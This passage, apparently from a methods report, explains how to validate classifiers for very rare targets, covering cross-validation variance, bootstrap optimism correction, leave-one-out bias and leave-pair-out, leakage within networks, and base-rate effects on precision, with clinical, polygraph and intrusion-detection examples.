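Another random division into folds might have produced 15 or 17 hits instead of 16. Repeating cross-validation with new divisions and averaging the results removes most of this variation, which *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) calls split noise. The paper distinguishes split noise from sampling variance, which comes from which cases happen to be in the dataset. Sampling variance depends only on the size of the dataset and of the training sets, so repetition cannot reduce it.

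A hundred repetitions would give the organisation 2,000 test results on positives, all from the same 20 people. If 1,800 of these were hits, treating them as independent would give a 95% interval from 89% to 91%, whereas 18 hits out of 20 gives an interval from 68% to 98.8%. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) explains that predictions for the same case are correlated across repetitions, because easy cases tend to come out right every time and unusual ones wrong. Anyone calculating an interval by resampling should therefore keep each person's results together.

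Retraining with new random seeds on one fixed split helps even less. According to *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), retraining averages out the randomness in training but leaves the error that comes from which cases are in the test set.

### Average performance and the final classifier

The organisation wants to know how well its final classifier will perform. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) showed in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation is better at estimating the average performance of classifiers trained the same way on many samples of the same size.

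Suppose again that 18 of the 20 positives happened to change their phone in the same month. The coincidence would appear in every fold, so each classifier would learn it from its training positives and use it to find most of the held-out ones. Cross-validation would give a high sensitivity, but the final classifier would do badly on new people. Most other samples of 20 would contain no such coincidence, so cross-validation's estimates could be about right on average across samples even though the estimate for this classifier is badly wrong.

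Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear models fitted by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, given the predictor values. A developer would learn just as much about that error by cross-validating a different dataset with the same predictor values and new outcomes. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate and the true error were only weakly correlated. The bootstrap has the same limitation, and so does holding out data and then retraining on all of it.

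Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that the difference between one model's error and the average error is often negligible. However, it can be substantial for flexible methods with many predictors, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

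Bates and colleagues also examined the confidence intervals that people usually attach to cross-validation results. The standard formula treats the n test errors as independent, but each case also helps to train the classifiers that face the other folds, so the errors are correlated. Let a₁ be the variance of one error, a₂ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two errors in different folds. With K folds, the variance of the average error is

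a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

The standard formula includes only a₁/n and omits the covariances. Since these are typically positive, the formula underestimates the variance and makes the interval too narrow. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered, 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time.

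Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance of its own error estimate, so there is no simple correction. Bates and colleagues instead run cross-validation on part of the data, compare the estimate with the error on a held-out fold, and repeat this many times to learn how large the gap usually is. They call their method nested cross-validation, a name also used for a method of tuning settings, but theirs is meant to measure uncertainty. In a similar simulation, it reduced the share of 90% intervals that missed the true error from 28% to 13%.

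The problem also occurs outside simulations. Roth calculated 95% intervals for the AUC in the usual way, from the spread of results across five folds. These intervals contained the AUC measured on a large held-out sample only 55% of the time.

If cross-validation gives the organisation 18 hits out of 20, the binomial interval from 68% to 98.8% is therefore probably too narrow as well. It assumes 20 independent tests of one classifier, but the results came from five classifiers with overlapping training data. If the factor of 1.6 applied here, the interval would be about 49 percentage points wide instead of 31. The right factor for the organisation's data is unknown.

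### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap measures performance on the training data, then estimates the optimism and subtracts it. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, describe the most widely used version, known as Harrell's bias correction:

1. Train a classifier on all n cases and measure its performance on the same cases. This is the apparent performance.
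2. Draw a bootstrap sample by picking n cases at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train a new classifier on the bootstrap sample, and measure its performance on that sample and on the original data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times or more.

With B bootstrap samples, the formula is

corrected performance = apparent performance − (1/B) × Σ (performance on bootstrap sample b − performance of the same classifier on the original data)

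The sum divided by B is the estimated optimism. The method assumes that a bootstrap sample differs from the original data in roughly the way the original data differ from the population.

Iba and colleagues illustrate optimism correction with 2,188 heart attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with eight predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. Correction lowered these to 0.810 and 0.811, so almost all the apparent benefit of the extra predictors was optimism.

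Bootstrap validation has to repeat every step of model building, including tuning, in each sample. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* kept its settings fixed across samples, so it describes its estimate of optimism as a lower bound.

### A test on millions of mental health visits

*Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared a hold-out set, cross-validation and the bootstrap on a rare target, suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The researchers estimated this risk using random forests with over a hundred predictors. Their development data covered 9,610,318 visits to seven health systems between 2009 and September 2014. Suicides followed 2,318 of these visits, but fewer people died, because one death could count for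 several visits.

They trained one model on a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half. They trained a second model on all the patients and estimated its performance with five-fold cross-validation and with 500 bootstrap samples. Finally, they applied both models to 3,754,137 visits from January 2015 to September 2017, 710 of which preceded a suicide. The thresholds in this table flag roughly the riskiest 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of visits, and precision is the number of flagged visits per 10,000 that preceded a suicide:

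| | Half-data model, held-out half | Half-data model, later visits | Full-data model, cross-validation | Full-data model, bootstrap | Full-data model, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.846 | 0.814 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.811 |
| Sensitivity, top 1% | 12.2% | 19.9% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 15.1% |
| Sensitivity, top 5% | 42.1% | 40.1% | 33.9% | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| Sensitivity, top 10% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
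| Sensitivity, top 25% | 78.5% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| Precision, top 1% | 27.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 41.7 | 23.7 |
| Precision, top 5% | 19.3 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 13.9 |
| Precision, top 10% | 12.2 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Precision, top 25% | 7.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 4.9 |

(The published table labels precision as per 100,000 visits, but this must be a slip, since it would make flagged visits less risky than the average visit. The study's counts fit a rate per 10,000.)

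Cross-validation came closest to the later AUC, and the bootstrap was furthest from it. Patients and medical practice changed between the two periods, which could explain part of the drop from any of the estimates. Those changes cannot explain why the bootstrap gave an AUC 0.046 higher than cross-validation, since both methods assessed the same model with the same data. The bootstrap also gave the highest sensitivity at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, its estimate happened to be closer to the later result than cross-validation's, but that later result is very uncertain (15.1%, interval 7.5% to 24.2%).

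For the full-data model, both methods overestimated precision at every threshold. Coley and colleagues attribute this to the base rate falling from 24 to 19 per 100,000 visits. The later precision at the 5% threshold amounts to about one suicide per 720 flagged visits.

The model trained on all the data and the model trained on half of it were equally good on the later visits, but someone relying on the bootstrap would have concluded that the first was better, with an AUC of 0.878 against 0.846. Doubling the training set gained nothing because half the data already contained over a thousand positive visits. The organisation has only 20 positives, so it could not expect its model to be equally good after holding out ten of them. The hold-out estimate was less precise, with an interval for the AUC 36% wider than the one from cross-validation.

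Coley and colleagues used the same folds to choose among 12 combinations of settings and to measure performance, instead of nesting the cross-validation. This may have raised the performance estimate, but probably only slightly, because there were 2,318 positive visits.

### Why the bootstrap failed here

The likely reason is that each bootstrap sample overlaps with the original data. The chance that n draws all miss a particular case is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 36.8%, so a bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the original cases on average. When the new classifier is tested on the original data, it has already been trained on most of those cases.

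The bootstrap optimism correction can still overstate sensitivity badly when a classifier memorises its training positives. If such a classifier flags all of those positives but only 50% of new ones, its apparent sensitivity is 100%, both on the original data and on each bootstrap sample. When it is trained on a bootstrap sample and tested on the original data, it flags the 63.2% of positives that it memorised and half of the other 36.8%, which makes 81.6%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18.4 percentage points and the corrected sensitivity is 81.6%, although the true figure is 50%.

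The .632 and .632+ variants of the bootstrap give more weight to the cases left out of each sample. The .632 estimate is 0.368 times the apparent performance plus 0.632 times the performance on the left-out cases. For the memorising classifier this gives 68%. The .632+ estimate increases the weight on the left-out cases as overfitting gets worse, and gives about 61% if the false-positive rate is close to zero. Both estimates are still too high because they include some of the apparent performance. Cross-validation would avoid this by testing each classifier only on cases it had not trained on.

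A logistic regression with a few predictors fits far simpler patterns than a random forest can and cannot memorise individual cases in this way, so the overlap does much less damage. Coley and colleagues suggest the overlap as the explanation for their results, but their study could not separate the effect of the random forest from the effects of the rare target, the number of predictors or the size of the dataset. They also kept the settings fixed across bootstrap samples, which may have hidden some of the optimism.

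### Simulations with simpler models

Iba and colleagues found that three bootstrap methods, Harrell's correction and both .632 variants, work well for simpler models with roughly ten or more positives per predictor. They simulated patients based on the heart attack data and built models with logistic regression, several penalised versions of it, and stepwise selection of predictors. The models had eight or 17 candidate predictors and between three and 40 positives per predictor. The researchers tested each model on 500,000 new simulated patients, so they knew its true AUC almost exactly.

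When there were three positives per predictor and half of the patients died, the apparent AUC was too high by 0.10 to 0.16. Harrell's correction reduced this overestimate to between 0.02 and 0.04. When only 6.25% of patients died, the remaining bias was 0.01 or less. The smallest of these datasets had about 24 positives, close to the organisation's 20. Despite the small average bias, the typical error of a single estimate was still about 0.05 for penalised regression on these small datasets.

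The organisation has several hundred candidate predictors, so it has less than a tenth of a positive example per predictor, far outside the range of these simulations. If it settled on a few predictors in advance and used penalised regression, the bootstrap would be a reasonable choice. If it wants an algorithm to search all the predictors for patterns, cross-validation is safer.

Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, showed that two common methods for putting intervals around bootstrap estimates are suited to the average performance of repeated model development. Users usually want to know about the final model instead. In their simulations, these intervals contained the final model's true AUC too rarely when there were few positives per predictor. A method that runs a second bootstrap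 within each bootstrap sample generally did better, and the difference was greater for calibration than for AUC. For the 17-predictor heart attack model, one of the common methods gave an interval of 0.88 to 0.92 for the calibration slope, while the new method gave 0.76 to 1.05. Only the first interval excludes 1, the ideal slope, and so would have ruled out a well-calibrated model.

Eertink, Heymans and colleagues (2022), in *External validation*, tested whether a small hold-out set adds anything to cross-validation. They simulated 500 patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and tested a model that predicts whether the disease will progress within two years. Repeated five-fold cross-validation on all 500 gave an average AUC of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Training on 400 patients and testing on the other 100 gave 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Holding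 out 100 patients therefore removed a fifth of the training data without making the estimate more precise. The bootstrap had a standard deviation of 0.02, but its average of 0.67 was further from the expected value of 0.73. The form of the model was fixed in advance, so these results do not cover the extra bias that comes from selecting predictors.

Testing on 100 newly simulated patients of the same kind was no more precise than testing on the hold-out set, but testing on a different kind of patient was useful. When all the new patients had stage 2 disease, the AUC fell to 0.59. Cross-validation and the bootstrap cannot reveal such a drop, because all their test cases come from the development data.

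## Leave-one-out testing and its hidden bias

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the developer trains a classifier on every case but one, scores the case left out, and repeats this for every case. With 20 positives, each classifier that scores a positive has learned from the other 19, so it should be nearly as good as the final classifier, which learns from all 20. The method also doesn't divide the data into random folds, so two analysts with the same data and training procedure get the same result.

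Leave-one-out is the usual choice when positives are scarcest, but it can give a badly wrong AUC. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, note that it still works when splitting the data into five or ten folds would leave some folds without a positive. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) recommends it for small, imbalanced datasets and cites a description of it as the "gold standard".

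### Pooled scores and the shifted average

An AUC compares the scores of positives with those of negatives, but each leave-one-out fold contains only one case. The developer therefore has to pool the scores from all the classifiers and calculate a single AUC. Each comparison is then between a positive scored by one classifier and a negative scored by another. The two classifiers share all but one of their training cases, but they differ systematically depending on the label of the case left out, so their scores are not fully comparable.

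Suppose a dataset has N cases, a share μ of them positive, and label each positive 1 and each negative 0. Removing a case with label y leaves a training set whose average label is

(μN − y) / (N − 1)

With N examples labelled 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the average training label is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the held-out example is positive than when it is negative. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) call this distributional bias.

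In a dataset of 100 cases with five positives, the training set is 4.04% positive (4 of 99) when a positive is left out and 5.05% positive (5 of 99) when a negative is left out. A model that simply predicts the training average for every case has a true AUC of 0.5, because it gives all new cases the same score. In leave-one-out testing, however, each positive scores 4.04% and each negative scores 5.05%, so all 475 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0. The size of the gap doesn't matter, because AUC depends only on order. With 20 positives in a million cases, the two averages differ by about one in a million, and the AUC would still be 0.

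Most classifiers also use the features of each case. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, described the same bias 18 years earlier, in a paper that Austin and colleagues do not cite. They split a classifier's score, expressed as log odds, into two parts:

log odds = log(likelihood ratio) + log(positives in training / negatives in training)

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a case's features are among positives than among negatives. Leaving out a case changes the training odds, which are the ratio of positives to negatives in the training data. In the example with 100 cases, the odds are 4 to 95 when a positive is held out and 5 to 94 when a negative is, so the positive starts with odds 21% lower. In the running example, the odds are only 5% lower, because one positive is a smaller share of 20 than of five. When the evidence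 is strong, differences in likelihood ratio easily outweigh this gap, but when the evidence is weak, the training odds can determine the ranking.

### Results on random and real data

Austin and colleagues first tested leave-one-out on random data, where a fair test should give an average AUC of 0.5. Each dataset had about 250 cases and 20 meaningless predictors. A dummy model that outputs the negative of the average training label got a perfect AUC of 1, because leaving out a positive case lowers that average and leaving out a negative case raises it. Ordinary classifiers tend to pull their scores towards the training average, so their AUCs were too low. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty averaged 0.23. Random forests averaged 0.48, as did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which scores a case by the labels of the most similar training cases.

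They then cut 49 public datasets down to 50 cases each. For penalised logistic regression, the median AUC was 0.74 with leave-one-out and 0.81 with a corrected version that keeps the training average constant. The correction made little difference where the classifier did well. On some of the harder datasets leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0, but the corrected AUC was never below 0.4.

The changes were much smaller for published biomedical models. The last two rows use methods that combine many small decision trees:

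| Target and method | Leave-one-out AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth, logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of cancer immunotherapy, logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

None of these changes would alter anyone's opinion of the model. A leave-one-out AUC of 0.8 is therefore probably close to the true value, but one near or below 0.5 is hard to interpret, because the classifier could be useless or could have found a weak but real pattern.

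A bias that makes classifiers look worse can also lead a developer to choose the wrong one. Stronger penalties worsen the bias because they pull scores closer to the training average. On random data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.48 with the weakest penalty and 0 with the strongest ones. When Austin and colleagues tuned the immunotherapy model, leave-one-out testing selected a far weaker penalty than the corrected version did. This is a serious problem for anyone with 20 positives, because ridge regression did far better than unpenalised regression in Minus and colleagues' smallest simulated samples.

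The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Science Advances* in November 2025. In *Recent paper*, a thread on the forum of the statistical software Stan, one commenter replied that the issue had long been known. The commenter expects less bias in measures that use the predicted probabilities directly, and considers the proposed correction "fine, too" alongside the traditional remedy of leaving out two cases.

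### Penalised models and other performance measures

Geroldinger and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised models. In their illustration of the bias, which used 20 cases with five chosen at random to be positive, leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression. They then simulated datasets of 50 or 100 people, a quarter or half of them positive, and checked each model on 100,000 new people. In the worst scenario, leave-one-out underestimated the AUC of ridge regression by an average of 0.274, about four times as much as for ordinary logistic regression.

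The same pattern appeared in a survey of 198 people, 29 of whom had diabetes. Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.54 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.468 for ridge regression, so the penalty appeared to make the model worse than guessing. The other resampling methods gave similar AUCs for the two models.

The bias also affects the discrimination slope, which is the average predicted probability among positives minus the average among negatives. It hardly affects the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), because each case's error is calculated without comparing classifiers. But the Brier score is little help when the target is very rare. In the running example, a model that gave everyone a probability of one in 50,000 would score 0.00002, where 0 is perfect.

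### Leave-pair-out

Leave-pair-out avoids the bias by comparing only scores from the same classifier:

1. Hold out one positive and one negative.
2. Train a classifier on all the other cases.
3. Score the two held-out cases and record whether the positive scores higher. A tie counts as half.
4. Repeat this for every possible pair of a positive and a negative. The AUC is the share of pairs in the right order.

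A model that outputs the training average now gives both cases the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, as it should be.

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, tested this on datasets with close to the organisation's 20 positives. They made 50 small datasets, each with 15 or 16 positives and 66 or 67 negatives, from 466,309 prenatal screening records that included 785 Down syndrome cases. They fitted a logistic regression with three predictors to each dataset and measured the model's true AUC on the other 49. They did the same with 150 datasets on emergency caesareans, each with 25 or 26 positives and five predictors.

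Leave-one-out systematically underestimated the AUC for both targets, while leave-pair-out had no significant bias. Using leave-pair-out instead reduced the error by a median of 0.010 for Down syndrome and 0.019 for caesareans. The bootstrap did about as well as leave-pair-out, as did ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times. A single ten-fold run was much less reliable. On one Down syndrome dataset, 50 runs with different random divisions gave AUCs from 0.805 to 0.964. Leave-pair-out always gives the same answer for the same data, and *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* shows that, under reasonable conditions, no K-fold scheme has a smaller variance for the AUC.

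The main drawback of leave-pair-out is computing time. With k positives among n cases, it requires training k(n − k) classifiers, which is 475 for the dataset of 100 cases but nearly 20 million for the organisation. Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011), in *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, note that efficient algorithms exist for regularised least squares, a close relative of penalised logistic regression. Other methods may have no such shortcut.

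Leave-pair-out also does not rank all the cases together, so it cannot be used to estimate sensitivity at a given threshold. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) solves this by holding out every possible pair, including pairs with the same label, and ranking each case by how many others it outscores. For 100 cases, this requires training 4,950 classifiers.

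The simulations by Montoya Perez and colleagues also show that the bias of leave-one-out depends on the number of predictors. In ridge regression on 30 cases, the bias was substantial with ten predictors and disappeared with 1,000. The organisation has several hundred predictors, so it might avoid much of the bias. But the simulations used one fixed penalty, and a stronger penalty could bring the bias back.

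### Rebalanced leave-one-out

Austin and colleagues used a corrected version called rebalanced leave-one-out. Each time the developer holds out a case, they also remove a random case with the opposite label from the training set. In the example with 100 cases, every training set then has four positives and 94 negatives, so its average label contains no information about the held-out case's label. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same procedure in 2007 as balanced leave-one-out.

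This takes 100 classifiers instead of the 475 for leave-pair-out, but classifiers tested on negatives also lose a randomly chosen positive from training, which adds some noise. The method still pools scores from different classifiers. Parker and colleagues point out that random differences between classifiers pull a pooled AUC towards 0.5, which cannot happen when both scores in a comparison come from the same classifier.

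Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in the preprint of their paper, warn against skipping the rebalancing and adjusting each score for the training average afterwards. The adjustment worked for logistic regression, but on random data it gave a nearest-neighbour classifier an AUC above 0.5 every time, and above 0.8 when the classes were very unequal. That classifier used only the most similar training case, so it could output only 0 or 1 and produced many ties. The adjustment broke every tie between a positive and a negative in the right direction. This error is more dangerous than the original one because it makes a useless classifier look good.

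Parker and colleagues suggest checking any procedure by shuffling the labels at random, rerunning the whole validation, and repeating this many times. The average AUC should be 0.5. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) used this check on classifiers that distinguish native from non-native readers by their eye movements. Its results show that pooling can bias ordinary cross-validation too. After shuffling, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 when the folds had unequal shares of each class, and 0.48 to 0.49 when they were balanced. Calculating the AUC within each fold brought it to about 0.5.

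### Testing each positive against many negatives

The organisation only needs to hold out its positives one at a time, not its negatives. It could set aside 500,000 negatives permanently and train 20 classifiers, each on 19 positives and all the remaining negatives. Each classifier would then rank its missing positive among the 500,000 negatives. Every training set would have the same proportion of positives, and every comparison would use scores from one classifier, so distributional bias could not arise. Averaging the fraction of negatives ranked below each positive would give the AUC. The share of positives with fewer than 500 negatives ranked above them would estimate sensitivity at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

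The 20 separate ranks are more informative than their average. Suppose 17 of the positives each have 50 negatives above them and the other three each have 200,000. The AUC is 0.94, the same as if all 20 positives had 30,000 negatives above them. But the first classifier finds 85% of the positives with a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, while the second finds none of them even at one in a thousand. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* favours leave-one-out partly for this reason, since results for each person make outliers easier to find. The three badly ranked positives might be mislabelled or belong to a type that the others do not represent.

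### When positives come from the same source

None of these corrections helps if the positives resemble each other because they came from the same source. Suppose the 20 positives belong to four networks of five people each, because investigators who identify one member usually find the others. When the organisation holds out one person, that person's four associates stay in the training set. They may live in the same city and call the same numbers. The classifier can find the held-out person through these similarities, so the test measures how well the classifier finds other members of known networks. It might find 95% of them but only 30% of the people in an undiscovered network.

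Rebalancing cannot fix this because the problem is not the number of positives in the training set. Similarly, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that a performance measure that adjusts for class imbalance cannot correct the leak that occurs when the same person's records appear in both the training and test sets.

Differences between sources can also be larger than the differences a classifier is meant to find. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) reports this for data from cancer patients in several studies. If most of an organisation's positives came from one source and its negatives from others, a classifier could get a high AUC by recognising the source. Leave-one-out testing would not reveal the problem, because each held-out positive would share the source's features with the positives used for training.

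The organisation can instead hold out a whole network at a time. Each classifier learns from 15 positives, and the test has only four independent results. Even if each classifier found members of its held-out network, the 95% upper limit on the share of networks missed entirely would be 53%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. If all 20 positives belonged to one network, this test would be impossible.

Even a held-out network may closely resemble the others. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning* (2025) examined materials science tests that were meant to use unfamiliar kinds of material. Most of the test data lay in regions that the training data covered well, so the tests overestimated how well the models would generalise. The organisation's four networks are similar in at least one way, because investigators found all of them. A network that has avoided detection may differ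 in the features that gave these four away.

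## Base rates: from error rates to the number of false alarms

Suppose the organisation sets a threshold at which its classifier flags 90% of positives and 0.1% of negatives. Among the million records, the classifier flags 18 of the 20 positives and about 1,000 of the 999,980 negatives. Only 1.8% of those roughly 1,018 flagged records are targets, although both error rates looked good.

### Bayes' rule for precision

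Let s be the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and μ the base rate. A randomly chosen record is a flagged positive with probability μs and a flagged negative with probability (1 − μ)f. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = μs / (μs + (1 − μ)f)

Dividing μs by (1 − μ)f gives the odds that a flag is correct:

odds = μ/(1 − μ) × s/f

In the running example, the odds that a random person is a target are 1 to 49,999. A flag multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 900, raising them to only about 1 to 56. For half of the flags to be correct, s/f would have to be 49,999. At a sensitivity of 90%, this requires a false-positive rate of about one in 56,000.

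The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 45% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Positives rise to 200 | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |

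When most alarms are false, halving the sensitivity lowers precision as much as doubling the false-positive rate. But a sensitivity of 90% has little room to improve, while the false-positive rate could fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Any large gain in precision from a better classifier therefore has to come from a lower false-positive rate. The organisation can't change how many targets exist, although it can sometimes search a smaller group in which they are more common.

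The false-positive rate is also much easier to measure than sensitivity. With 500,000 held-out negatives, the 95% interval for a measured rate of 0.1% runs from 0.091% to 0.109%. For sensitivity, 18 hits out of 20 give, at best, an interval from 68% to 98.8%. Across that range, though, precision varies only from 1.3% to 1.9%. Twenty positives are therefore enough to show that nearly all the flags will be wrong, even though they are too few to measure sensitivity well.

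At stricter thresholds, the false-positive rate becomes hard to measure too. If it were one in 100,000, the 500,000 negatives would produce about five false alarms, and the 95% interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7. Even if the sensitivity were known to be 90%, precision could be anywhere from 44% to 85%.

### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the neglect of a base rate in favour of evidence about the particular case, as when someone concludes from a classifier's 90% sensitivity that a flagged person is probably a target. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) illustrates it with a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was Green. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly call 12 Green cabs green and mistakenly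 call 17 Blue cabs green, so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. The median answer from participants in the experiments was 80%.

Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them. In one earlier experiment, half of the participants said that only the witness's reliability mattered, even though the options included a correct explanation of why both figures did. Training in medicine does not seem to prevent the mistake. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes research in which clinicians often confused precision with sensitivity and got the right answer only 10% of the time. Those clinicians had received the information as probabilities. Counting people, as in the example of the 1,018 files, makes the calculation easier, according to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*

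Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, the same as in the running example. With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% would only reduce this to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine, even with perfect sensitivity.

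Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate near one in 100,000, and that some types of detector fell far short of it. The conclusion depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half of its alarms were false, but nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

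The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation for the screening of US government employees. It concerns 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the Council expected from a real polygraph:

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
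| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

In the earlier table, the false-positive rate fell while sensitivity stayed at 90%, which would require a better classifier. Here only the threshold changes. The higher threshold improves precision tenfold, but the test then misses most of the spies.

The appendix *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* compares the effects of a better test and a higher base rate. When one in 1,000 people tested is a spy and the test's sensitivity is 50%, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces false alarms per spy caught from 545 to 70. If half of the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal investigation, the better test would produce 0.07 false alarms per guilty person caught.

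Negative results are also easy to misread. With the higher threshold, eight of the 9,959 employees who pass the polygraph are spies, or one in 1,245, compared with one in 1,000 before anyone took the test. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials that passing clears an employee of suspicion.

### Precision measured on an enriched test set

Test sets for rare targets usually contain a much larger share of positives than the population does, because developers include every positive they have but only some of the negatives. Suppose the organisation cross-validated its classifier on all 20 positives and 1,000 negatives. It would expect 18 true alarms and one false alarm, for a precision of 95%. That figure would be correct for a population in which one person in 51 is a target, but in the organisation's population precision is 1.8%.

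Precision can vary with the base rate in ordinary use too. According to *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, a prenatal screening test for chromosomal disorders has a precision of 2% among 20-year-old mothers, for whom the base rate is one in 1,000. Among 42-year-olds the base rate is one in 38, and the same test has a precision of 34%.

The organisation can correct the 95% figure by measuring sensitivity and the false-positive rate on the enriched test set, then putting them into Bayes' rule with the real base rate. Brabec and colleagues recommend this over the common practice of discarding cases until the test set has the desired base rate. Discarding cases would not work here, because a test set with 1,000 negatives would need only 0.02 positives to match the real base rate.

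Brabec and colleagues compared the two methods on a classifier that looks for agama lizards in photographs. Agamas appeared in 0.1% of the images, and the researchers wanted to know how the classifier would perform if they appeared in 1%. They first used the formula with all the images. Then they discarded negatives at random until 5,000 images remained, and did this 30 times. The results varied considerably between random selections because each contained only a fraction of the negatives.

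The formula cannot make up for a shortage of negatives, either. One false alarm among 1,000 negatives is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Over the million records, that is 25 to 5,600 false alarms, and a precision from 42% down to 0.3%. If the test had produced no false alarms, its uncorrected precision would have been 100%, but the rule of three would still allow for up to 3,000 false alarms in the population.

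Brabec and colleagues proved a general limit on the error in precision that results from uncertainty in sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Suppose sensitivity is 60%, give or take 6 percentage points, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.01 points. Each estimate is then uncertain by a tenth of its value, so precision can be off by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the base rate. If the margin on the false-positive rate grows to 0.05 points, half the rate itself, the limit rises to 50 points.

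An enriched test set can also favour the wrong classifier. Suppose one classifier flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives, while another flags 50% and 0.01%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is a common way to compare them. The first classifier scores higher on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives (0.94 against 0.67), but the second scores higher at the organisation's base rate (0.15 against 0.004).

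The correction assumes that both error rates are the same in the test set as in the population, so the organisation should draw its test negatives at random from that population. If it used its own office staff, who may look nothing like targets, the measured false-positive rate would probably be too low. If it used people whom investigators had suspected and then cleared, the measured rate would probably be too high.

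### Positives hidden among the negatives

The organisation counts anyone it hasn't identified as a positive as a negative, so some of its apparent false alarms may be correct. Suppose there are 180 undiscovered targets and the classifier flags 162 of them. It still flags 1,018 people in total, but the correct flags now include these 162 as well as the 18 known targets, so precision is 18% instead of 1.8%.

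Even with ten times the known number of targets, more than four fifths of the flags would be wrong. The National Research Council made a similar argument about spies. It noted that screeners never know the actual base rate, but judged that the rate would be very low even if there were ten times as many major threats as the press had reported.

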